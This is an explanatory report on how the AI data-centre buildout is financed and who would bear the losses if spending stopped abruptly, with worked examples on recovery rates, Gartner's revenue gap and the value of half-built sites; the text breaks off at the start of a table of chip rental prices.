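# Stranded assets from the AI data-centre buildout: what happens to debt and capital if investment stops abruptly

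## What is being built, who pays for it, and when is it stranded?

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Companies are now building data centres faster than their own earnings can pay for them, so a growing share of the money comes from lenders, who expect to be repaid from rent and computing fees that mostly lie years ahead. If the spending stopped abruptly, some of the buildings, chips and power lines would become stranded assets, meaning they would never earn back their cost. Existing contracts largely determine who would bear the loss. As of early December 2026, no such stop has happened.

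### One campus

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a typical campus for training AI models at $8.2 billion. The campus draws 200 megawatts (MW) nearly around the clock, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs roughly $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. The computing hardware costs $5.6 billion, assuming 70% of the capacity serves graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at $40 million per megawatt.

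That total, equivalent to $41 million per megawatt, is on the high side. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives $21 million to $31 million per megawatt with servers included, which would put the same campus at $4.2 billion to $6.2 billion. The two sources roughly agree on the cost of the shell but differ on the cost of the hardware. The proportions spent on each are more reliable. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and 35% into data centres, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's two thirds and one third.

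The split in spending matters because servers and data centres age at different rates. Alphabet estimates a useful life of six years for its servers and seven to forty years for its data centres. Most of the money goes into the servers, which wear out or become outdated first.

### The parties

A property developer finds land, secures power and builds the data centre. Some developers, such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, used to mine cryptocurrency and already had grid connections. Many of them supply only the powered building, and the tenant provides the chips.

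The best tenants are hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), which also build data centres for themselves. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are at the end of the chain. They train and sell the models, and buy or rent the computing power to do so. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026. They got much of their capacity through hyperscalers, and so in effect relied on the larger companies' creditworthiness.

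Chipmakers sell the hardware and increasingly help their customers pay for it. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any capacity that CoreWeave failed to sell through early 2032. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* cites the deal as a way of turning chips into collateral that a lender will accept. The loans come from banks, bond funds, insurers, pension funds and private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. Private lenders negotiate directly with the borrower and usually keep the loan until it falls due (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*).

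The roles of supplier, investor and customer overlap a good deal. One company can play all three for the same neocloud, so the companies involved can look independent of each other when they all depend on demand for AI.

### Four ways of paying

Company cash used to cover most of the buildout's cost, but it no longer does. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left from its operations after capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the September quarter, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment.

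A company can instead sell bonds in its own name. Hyperscalers sold about $120 billion of these bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026.

The third way is to set up a project company, a separate legal entity that owns one project and borrows against it. Its lenders study the lease more closely than the land, since the rent will repay them. They typically make a short-term loan for construction, which the company refinances with longer-term debt once the tenant is paying rent. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known deal of this kind.

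Finally, a borrower can pledge the chips as collateral. If it stops paying, the lender takes and sells them, though nobody yet knows what large numbers of used chips would fetch.

Chicago Booth has estimated how much debt is outstanding in each form:

| Type of debt | Outstanding, 2026 estimate | What normally repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | about $520 billion | The whole company's earnings |
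| Project and data-centre finance | about $250 billion | Rent from particular sites |
| Private credit | about $200 billion | Varies from deal to deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60 billion | Rent and other income from specific assets |
| Loans to specialist computing firms, secured on GPUs and other assets | about $35 billion | Fees for computing, then sale of the collateral |

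The private credit figure is the least certain in the table. Chicago Booth labels it an estimate rather than an observed total. Aldasoro and colleagues also find a little over $200 billion, but their "AI firms" include big-data and cloud businesses generally, so the similar figure is weaker support than it seems. The table also omits leases that have not yet begun and chipmakers' promises to support their customers' debts.

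### Who gets paid first

Debt is money that the borrower must repay on fixed terms. Equity is the owners' stake, which entitles them to whatever is left after the lenders are paid. That may be a great deal or nothing. In the order of payment, senior lenders come first, then junior lenders, then owners. Junior lenders charge more interest than senior ones because they rank lower.

The building and power connection of the 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts borrowing on such physical assets at 70 to 80% of cost. At 75%, a project company would owe $1.95 billion and its owners would have put in $0.65 billion. If the tenant left and the site sold for $1.5 billion, the owners would get nothing and the lenders would get back $1.5 billion of their $1.95 billion. Their recovery rate, the share of debt that creditors get back after a default, would be 77%. That is an average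 across all the lenders. If $1.5 billion of the debt was senior and $0.45 billion junior, the senior lenders would recover everything and the junior lenders nothing.

That result could change if the lenders in the example had recourse, which is the right to claim from the parent company or a guarantor as well as from the project's assets. With full recourse, they could pursue a solvent parent for the missing $0.45 billion. But most construction loans for data centres give only limited recourse, according to *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

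Developers with several sites may also borrow through a holding company that owns the project companies. The holding company's lender typically has a claim on the shares in each project company but not on the buildings. Even if its loan is called senior, it is repaid from a site only after that project's own lenders. If those lenders are not repaid in full, the shares are worth nothing.

### How much money

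At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected combined capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, of which they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Fitzgerald, who compiled the figures, thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. The 2026 total excludes Oracle, the neoclouds and the independent developers, but includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. ArentFox Schiff reported in July that roughly $450 billion of a projected $660–690 billion for the five largest technology companies would go directly to AI infrastructure.

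Two totals have been published for AI-related debt raised in 2026. *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports $599 billion worldwide by 29 November, against $226 billion in all of 2025. Borrowers with investment-grade ratings (the safer ones) raised most of it, followed by issuers of high-yield bonds, leveraged loans and private debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's measure had already passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

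According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed's number includes public offerings and privately sold bonds that big institutions can trade among themselves, but excludes placements made directly with a few investors. It is still the larger number, and its category, "advanced computing", is presumably broader than "AI-related". Neither total is a subset of the other, so the difference between them does not measure private credit.

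Bond sales by cloud companies and data-centre developers alone totalled nearly $368 billion as of late October, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to Bloomberg data cited by 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. All of these figures are sums raised during a year. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing is still owed, in addition to an unknown amount of private credit.

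Many discussions of AI debt still rely on a 2025 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that is now out of date. It put the investment needed over 2025–2028 at $2.9 trillion, about 60% of it equity and 40% debt. It expected private credit to supply about $800 billion of the debt, corporate bonds $200 billion and structured finance (securities backed by pools of assets) $150 billion. Goldman Sachs now expects $5.3 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported their first-quarter results for 2026. Bloomberg's analysts expect hyperscalers and neoclouds to spend nearly $4.5 trillion in the next three years. These forecasts cover different periods and companies, so they are not directly comparable, but Bloomberg's figure is about double Morgan Stanley's per year.

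Public bonds have also supplied a much larger share of the financing so far than Morgan Stanley's older forecast implied. That forecast included $200 billion of corporate bonds over four years, but an estimate cited by EconoTimes puts the five hyperscalers' bond sales at between $228 billion and $296 billion in 2026 alone. Cleary Gottlieb and 董 report the two newer totals without a breakdown by type of debt, which is probably why the old split is still cited.

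### When an asset is stranded

A stranded asset is one that can no longer earn back what its owner spent on it. A data centre can be stranded because no tenant will pay enough rent, because nobody will lend the money to finish a half-built site, or because the developer can't get permits. A New York State moratorium that took effect on 14 July 2026, for example, pauses environmental permits for hyperscale data centres for up to a year. Cleary Gottlieb warns that developers who neglect permits and local opposition may be left with "stranded sites".

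The test compares the asset's original cost with everything it can still bring in, including its salvage value (what it would sell for in its next best use). In the example above, the $2.6 billion site was worth $1.5 billion after the tenant left, so $1.1 billion of the spending is stranded. The building may be usable, and a buyer who pays $1.5 billion can charge lower rent and make a decent profit, but the first owner has still lost $1.1 billion.

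An asset can also be stranded without a default. If a hyperscaler had built the same site with its own cash, it would record an impairment of $1.1 billion (the accounting loss when an asset is worth less than the figure in the books), and no lender would lose money. The loss occurs with or without debt, but the debt determines who bears it and whether anyone has to go to court over it.

### Spent, committed and announced

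Only money already spent can be stranded in this strict sense. This includes the $515 billion that four companies spent in the first nine months of 2026 and the borrowed money that project companies have spent on buildings and chips.

The Fed counts more than $3 trillion of future contractual obligations at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Over $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started. The rest, more than $2 trillion, consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, which are promises to make up the difference if an asset sells for less than an agreed minimum. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year.

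The $3 trillion is a maximum, and it includes payments due many years from now at face value. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the sum from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. The sum also overlaps with the debt totals, because developers borrow against leases that hyperscalers have signed. Adding the two would count the same future rent once as the tenant's commitment and again through the developer's loan, which the rent repays.

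Announced projects far exceed those under construction and are much easier to cancel. Van Nieuwerburgh cites about 50 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity installed in the United States, 36 GW under construction, and plans that could add as much as 200 GW between 2026 and 2032. At the price of the standard campus, 200 GW would cost $8.2 trillion. A developer who cancels before anyone has signed for the chips or the building loses the deposits, the cost of the design work and perhaps some money on overpriced land. Stopping is a bigger problem for the 36 GW under construction, which is partly paid for and earns nothing until it is complete.

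### Three kinds of stop

"The spending stops" can describe quite different events, and each would reach the 200-megawatt campus at a different point.

If the big buyers stopped placing new orders, chipmakers and builders would lose sales, and announced sites would lose their likely tenants. A finished campus with a solvent tenant would carry on, because the tenant would still owe rent under the lease, and that rent pays the lenders. Share prices would presumably fall hard, but Chicago Booth points out that a fall in a company's market value does not by itself cause its bonds to default.

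If lenders stop lending while orders continue, a campus under construction is in trouble at once because it needs money every month. A finished campus may be in trouble later, when its loan falls due. The average private credit loan to an AI firm runs for 4.7 years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, but the building should last for decades, so the owner may have to borrow again several times. Even an owner that has paid every instalment on time can still fail if it cannot get a new loan when it needs one.

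If tenants stop paying, even finished and occupied buildings lose rental income, and lenders must fall back on guarantees, recourse or a sale. A tenant that declines to renew its lease has not defaulted and may owe only what its exit terms require. Hyperscalers own many data centres and rent others, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that in a downturn they might move work out of the rented ones first.

One kind of stop can cause another. A neocloud that cannot borrow to buy chips has little use for the building it has leased, and will soon have little income to pay the rent. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a tenant may have the right to end its lease if the building is late, so a lender that holds back the last part of a construction loan may lose the rent that would have repaid what it had already lent.

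## What could make the spending stop suddenly?

Lenders could stop the spending fastest, because they don't have to offer builders new loans. The other likely causes are disappointing revenue, cheaper computing, being refused power or permits, and a legal pause. These mostly take effect over months or years, but any of them could frighten lenders into stopping much sooner. This partly happened in 2026, when new AI debt fell by about 80% between June and September, then recovered by the end of November.

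### Five causes and how fast they work

Bond funding can stop suddenly because investors can decline to buy the next issue without giving a reason. Loans already signed are slower to stop because the lender has promised to pay out as work proceeds, provided the borrower meets its conditions. Investors may also pull back from sound and unsound borrowers alike. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, warned in November that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because it is hard to know who holds the risk.

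AI developers are planning projects that cost far more than the developers earn, so they need investors to believe in their growth. A couple of bad quarters could cut off their funding well before their data-centre leases end. A revenue shortfall may take years to affect a finished data centre with a long lease. Leases at Blue Owl, a large investment firm, generally run for 15 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026).

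Cheaper computing could raise or lower total spending. If a new chip halves the cost of a task, customers must run twice as many tasks to keep spending level. They may well do so, but the owner of an older chip still has to match the new price. Long contracts delay that price cut until renewal. Companies that lease buildings for longer than they rent out the chips inside them, as CoreWeave does, would be hurt first.

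Power and planning problems usually stop one site at a time. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) describes two cases at the neocloud Nscale. Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion deal if a major project in West Virginia is delayed. At Loughton in England, the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s, and the *Telegraph* reported in October that Microsoft had pulled out as the site's main customer. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged.

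Congress could also order a pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to a November article in the magazine *Reason*. In early December the news site *Transformer* described three other major proposals that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None of the four is law, and most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. During a pause on development, companies could presumably keep using data centres to run existing models for customers. Campuses built for training would be hit hardest. Lenders would probably react while a bill was still in Congress, before knowing whether owners could claim compensation.

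### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

On 14 October the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide from 2025 through 2030, as Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. Nearly $1 trillion of that falls in 2026 and $6 trillion in the following four years. Data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover the spending, its financing costs and a 12% return on the invested capital. Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, which would leave them at least $4.9 trillion short.

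The $3.6 trillion is only the owners' share of what customers pay for AI. Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and attributes at most 30% of revenue to the buildings and chips. The rest goes to companies that sell models and applications. The $4.4 trillion is presumably revenue for 2030 alone, since 30% of it is only $1.3 trillion. At a 30% share, the owners would receive their $3.6 trillion if total revenue over the whole period were $12 trillion.

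Gartner's other figure, more than $3.5 trillion "exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030, measures potential accounting losses. If a company buys a server for $100 and needs $113 of revenue to earn its target return, but has received only $48 by 2030, the revenue gap is $65. If the company has already recorded $40 of depreciation, the server's book value is $60. If the server can bring in only another $20, the impairment is $40. The revenue gap includes profit the owner hoped for but never received, which can't be written off because it was never in the books. "Exposed" means that the losses are possible, not that Gartner expects all of them.

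The most important assumption is the cut-off date. Gartner expects annual spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, and a server installed that year will have run for only a few months by year-end, yet the $8.5 trillion includes its full cost. The second column below instead spreads the cost of each asset over six years, the useful life Alphabet estimates for its servers. It assumes spending of $1.1 trillion in 2027, $1.3 trillion in 2028, $1.6 trillion in 2029 and $2 trillion in 2030, which matches Gartner's total, and a 12% annual return on the cost not yet written off.

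| Through 2030 | Gartner's sum | Cost spread over six years (example) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost to recover | $7.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| Financing and return | $1.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue needed | $8.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| Revenue expected | $3.6 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Gap | $4.9 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

Most of the gap is therefore due to timing. The remaining shortfall is still serious, particularly as neither column includes electricity, staff or other running costs. If everything wore out in four years instead of six, the gap in the example would be $1.7 trillion. In the six-year version, later revenue from ageing chips would have to cover the $4.5 trillion of cost still unrecovered at the end of 2030.

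Gartner expects the 12% return to arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) reached a similar view a year earlier, with smaller numbers. It forecast nearly $4 trillion of spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of revenue, followed by a crossover in 2032 and large gains by the middle of that decade. Cooter's *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain also found a gap between spending and revenue. The forecasters agree that the returns will come late, if at all. A company with plenty of cash can wait until 2032, but a company with a loan due in 2028 may not be able to.

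The 30% share is harder to check. In June Gartner forecast an AI cloud market of $267 billion in 2030, with neoclouds taking 20%, or about $53 billion. If data-centre owners earn $1.3 trillion from AI that year, most of it must come from outside that market, for example from hyperscalers' own products. Deciding how much search or office-software revenue to credit to the chips behind it is largely a judgement call, and crediting more would shrink the gap. Neoclouds have no such products to rely on. Gartner expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk*).

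The forecast also assumes that spending continues at its current pace. If spending stopped at the end of 2026, companies would have spent about $1.5 trillion of Gartner's $7.5 trillion. They would still owe money on binding orders and leases, but an early stop would strand less capital than a late one because they would not have spent the $6 trillion planned for later.

### Why lenders might keep paying

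*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in August 2026, argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the buildout. It uses Anthropic as a test case. The company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

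About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. A project company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The debt has three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
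| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers any remaining shortfall for the senior lenders, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders rank lower and don't have that support, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The operator Fluidstack will rent them and supply Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, lenders still charge 7.75%. Google's support for each building there starts only when its lease begins, so until then lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the work.

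The study shows that lenders will finance very large projects years before the income arrives, but it is weaker evidence that they trust AI developers. This is because only the $4.5 billion junior layer, about 9% of the debt, is not backed by Broadcom or Google. If those two companies became less willing to give guarantees, the same lenders might demand much higher interest or refuse to lend.

Revenue growth supports Epoch AI's optimism. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. But together these come to about $72 billion, while Gartner expects companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure this year.

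Customers' behaviour also suggests that computing power is scarce. Fluidstack signed an initial ten-year lease at Lake Mariner for buildings that TeraWulf had not yet delivered, and Anthropic spread its expansion over several developers partly because sites with power, permits and a grid connection are hard to find. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. This scarcity makes a sudden collapse in demand less likely in the near term, although customers who fear a shortage may reserve more than they turn out to need.

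### Investment that depends on other investors

In *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero offers a reason why optimists and pessimists could both be right. In his model, high investment can pay for itself, but only while investors expect each other to keep investing.

The model turns on *q*, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Companies invest more when *q* is high, because the market values a new asset at more than it costs to build:

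growth rate of capital = ψ × ln(*q*) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With ψ = 0.5 and δ = 10%, values chosen only for illustration, the capital stock grows by about 10% a year when *q* is 1.5. When *q* is 1.22, new investment just replaces what wears out. When *q* is 1, nobody invests and the stock shrinks by 10% a year. The capital stock can change only gradually, but *q* is a price and can fall in a day, so an investment boom can stop suddenly without any change in the technology.

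An investment boom normally limits itself because each extra machine earns less than the last. AI weakens this effect in two ways. First, AI capital can do work that people did before, so adding more of it is like adding workers. This keeps up the return on capital until AI deployment reaches its limit. Second, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. As their savings grow, they accept a lower return, which justifies the high prices that started the boom.

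For some parameter values, the economy then has two stable states, one with little capital and high interest rates and another with plenty of capital and low rates. If investors believe the economy will reach the second, *q* jumps, companies build, and the belief comes true. If they lose confidence on the way, prices drop, building stops, and the economy slides back, even though each investor acted sensibly both before and after losing confidence.

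In Caballero's model, sufficiently productive AI leaves only the high-capital outcome, which removes this danger. Higher borrowing costs or faster obsolescence can instead eliminate the high-capital outcome. So two of the causes above, more expensive loans and better chips, could end the boom even if investors stayed confident. The model doesn't establish which case applies to the real economy. Its capitalists also own all the capital themselves, so it has no lenders waiting for repayment. With debt, a loss of confidence would presumably do more damage, because borrowers may have to repay before prices recover.

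### The strain of autumn 2026

The figures for the autumn fall in borrowing come from a Morgan Stanley report, which 高 summarises in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. Global AI-related debt sales peaked at $113 billion in June and fell every month to about $23 billion in September. American investment-grade borrowers sold no AI bonds in their home market that month. Borrowing continued in other markets, where Amazon raised £4.25 billion in sterling and the Japanese investor SoftBank sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds.

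Morgan Stanley called it a pause, not a retreat, and gave three reasons. The hyperscalers had done much of their borrowing early in the year. Permits, power and local politics were holding up new sites. Interest rates had also climbed, with the ten-year US Treasury yield above 5%, so some projects had to renegotiate their terms. The first reason is harmless, but the other two are early forms of the causes above. Investors may also have been reaching the limit of how much AI debt they wanted. In October, credit strategists complained that years of poorly signalled AI bond sales were straining portfolios (Baird-Remba, 2026, *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*).

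Events since then have mostly supported Morgan Stanley. It counted $466 billion of AI-related debt from January to September. EconoTimes reported $489 billion for the year so far in a headline on 30 October, and $599 billion by 28 November. If all three totals belong to one series, borrowers raised only about $23 billion in October and then $110 billion in November, almost as much as in June. The totals may come from different series, because published figures for 2025 differ by $10 billion, but an error of that size would not hide the November rebound. The year's total also passed the $570 billion that Morgan Stanley forecast in June, according to California Telegraph's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

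The strong borrowers felt little of this. Morgan Stanley considers the best-rated hyperscalers largely insensitive to interest rates because they have more cash than debt. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found in November that the extra interest on corporate bonds over government bonds was still below its long-run median and had risen only slightly for high-yield borrowers. Weaker companies had a harder time in October. One CoreWeave bond yielded more than 15%, debt tied to an Oracle project traded below face value, and SB Energy's share sale was on hold. More money was also leaving some private credit funds than coming in, so they had less to lend and were limiting withdrawals. Of the 23 market contacts the Fed surveyed in September and October, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

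Construction trouble is more widespread, though the counts are rough. Parekh cites three estimates from the *Financial Times*. The data firm RegLayer found at least 47 large data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026. The research firm Bernstein judged only about 35% of the planned US pipeline credible. The newspaper's own research found that more than 1,000 American communities had tried to introduce moratoria or other restrictions. The 47 projects include delayed ones that may still open, and much of the pipeline that Bernstein doubts would probably never have attracted a lender. Neither figure measures stranded assets, but both suggest that spending could fall well short of the plans even if credit stays available.

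Delays to a data-centre project become dangerous when a loan is about to fall due. On 27 October the rating agency Moody's pointed to a large volume of loans maturing in 2027–2029 across all sectors, not just AI. Moody's also warned that late construction, power or tenants can postpone income and make refinancing harder, and that a completed building may still have no electricity or paying users.

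A rise in interest rates can cause the same difficulty even if a campus opens on time. Suppose the 200-megawatt site from the previous section, with its $1.95 billion of debt, earns $195 million a year after running costs. Suppose also that lenders want income of at least one and a half times the interest. At 6% interest the owner could borrow up to $2.17 billion, enough to replace the old loan. At 8% the limit falls to about $1.63 billion, and the owner would have to find roughly $325 million or default.

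## What is a half-finished data centre worth?

A half-finished data centre may be worth nothing if the building is incomplete and nobody wants to finish it. A buyer will pay at most the value of the completed building minus the cost of completing it, and in a downturn that can be zero. A campus with a complete building, live power and half its chips is worth more. If its owner had spent $5.4 billion, it might sell for $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, depending mostly on the price of used chips.

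### Who else could use the parts

The lifetimes below for cooling, power equipment and networking are rough engineering norms.

| Part | Who else could use it | How long it lasts | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Warehouses, factories, farms | Indefinitely | Poor in remote places |
| Grid connection | Another data centre or a factory on the same site | Decades | Goes with the site, if the utility agrees |
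| Building | Another data-centre operator | Up to 40 years | Few other uses |
| Cooling | An operator with similar racks | 15–20 years | Chillers can move, pipework can't |
| Transformers, switchgear, generators | Utilities, factories, hospitals | 20–40 years | Good while new equipment is scarce |
| Networking | Other AI clusters | About 5 years | Best when sold with the chips |
| Chips | Neoclouds, AI developers, universities | Three to six years, disputed | Active market, poor price data |

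The building is the most specialised of the long-lived parts. Manzi, Georges and colleagues at S&P Global have seen few owners convert data centres to other uses, although some warehouses and offices have become data centres. The most realistic buyer is another data-centre operator, who may want a different kind of building. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of ordinary cloud servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, which air can cool, while an AI rack draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and needs liquid cooling. An ordinary cloud company would pay for cooling it doesn't need, and the building may need an expensive refit for the next generation of AI chips.

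Location also limits how a site can be reused. Developers can build training campuses far from cities because training doesn't require quick responses to users. Running models for customers often does, so a remote campus may struggle to switch to that work. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that if demand moves elsewhere or chips change quickly, a data centre's economic life may be shorter than the term of its financing.

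Buildings in good condition have stood empty before. Manzi and colleagues report vacancy rates of 50% to 70% in Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley after the dot-com boom. In Quebec, the telecoms company Ericsson abandoned a $1.3 billion data centre ten months after its construction in 2016, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. An American property company bought it, but it was still mostly vacant in 2020, with a skeleton crew looking after it.

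Power equipment has more potential buyers. The consulting firm CRA (2025) reported a wait of several years for a new gas turbine, so a buyer might pay close to full price for one that is ready to ship. That holds if one campus fails, but if the whole industry stopped building, cancelled orders would shorten the wait and remove much of the premium for quick delivery.

Chips and networking are usually worth more together. On 7 December Elon Musk said rents were rising for large clusters with fast links and falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that don't need such links, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Musk has an interest in that view because his company SpaceX rents out AI chips, but the distinction makes sense, since training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Half the hardware for the 200-megawatt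 campus would be roughly 50,000 GPUs, which would make a valuable cluster only if the networking had arrived with them.

A buyer of the whole site would also want the software rights, the customer contracts and someone who can run it. *AI Compute Infrastructure*, from the credit rating agency KBRA, therefore treats the durability of the cash flow as more important to lenders than the hardware alone.

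### Why an unfinished building can be worth less than its materials

Investors value a finished, occupied building by dividing its yearly income by the return they want, known as the capitalisation rate. Manzi and colleagues cite a record low of 4.4% for data centres in 2025. The building and power connection of the 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion and were assumed to earn $195 million a year. At a 4.4% rate, they would be worth $4.4 billion.

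This helps explain why one developer wanted to borrow 150% of the cost of construction, a request described in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025). The developer argued that the building's value would jump once rent started coming in. Interest rates have since risen, so buyers today would probably want a higher return than 4.4%.

Now suppose that construction is only half complete, with $1.3 billion spent and $1.3 billion to go. The figures for a stop are illustrative:

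| | Good market | After a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income once occupied | $195 million | $109 million |
| Return buyers want | 4.4% | 7% |
| Value when finished | $4.43 billion | $1.56 billion |
| Cost to finish | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Allowance for delay, risk and profit | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Value half-built | $2.83 billion | Nothing |

In the good market, the half-built site is worth more than twice what the owner has spent. After investment stops, a finished building would still fetch 60% of its cost, but nobody would pay anything for the half-built one as a construction project. The $1.3 billion already spent doesn't raise the price, because the buyer cares only about the cost of finishing the building and the income it will earn afterwards.

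The seller of a half-finished data centre is left with the land, the grid connection and any equipment that is easy to remove. The concrete, steel and cable on the site may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but getting them out can cost more than they would fetch, because contractors have already poured the concrete, cut the cable to length and buried much of the pipework. A stalled site also costs money to guard and keep dry, and its permits and equipment warranties may expire.

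### Why the grid connection may be worth the most

The grid connection and related power works cost about $0.4 billion, or 5% of the cost of the finished campus, but they may be the most valuable part to a buyer, who could redesign or even demolish the building and keep the power connection. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) argues that getting power early can matter more than getting it cheaply. Its model sizes the power equipment for the highest possible draw, although average demand is much lower, so an operator with flexible workloads might fit more computers behind the same connection.

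Contract prices give a rough idea of what the time is worth. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers pay about $40 million per megawatt per year for AI computing on commitments of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years.

Nscale's price averages $13.45 million per megawatt a year. If the capacity costs $10 million per megawatt a year, 200 megawatts would leave $690 million a year before electricity and other running costs. A buyer who would otherwise lose two years of that income might pay up to $1.4 billion for an existing connection, more than three times what the connection cost.

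But at $9.7 million, the price in Microsoft's contract with the neocloud IREN, nothing would be left over, so the early start would be worth nothing to an AI company. A connection is therefore very valuable if one developer fails during a power shortage, but much less valuable if everyone stops building. It should still keep more of its value than an unfinished building, because a factory can use it too. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a note on AI lending by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, similarly argues that scarce power and ready sites can preserve value when the hardware needs replacing.

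### What chips rent and sell for

Rental prices are the best evidence of what AI chips are worth, because customers rent chips all the time and several firms track what they pay. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the B200 and B300 are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Date and measure |
|---|---|---|
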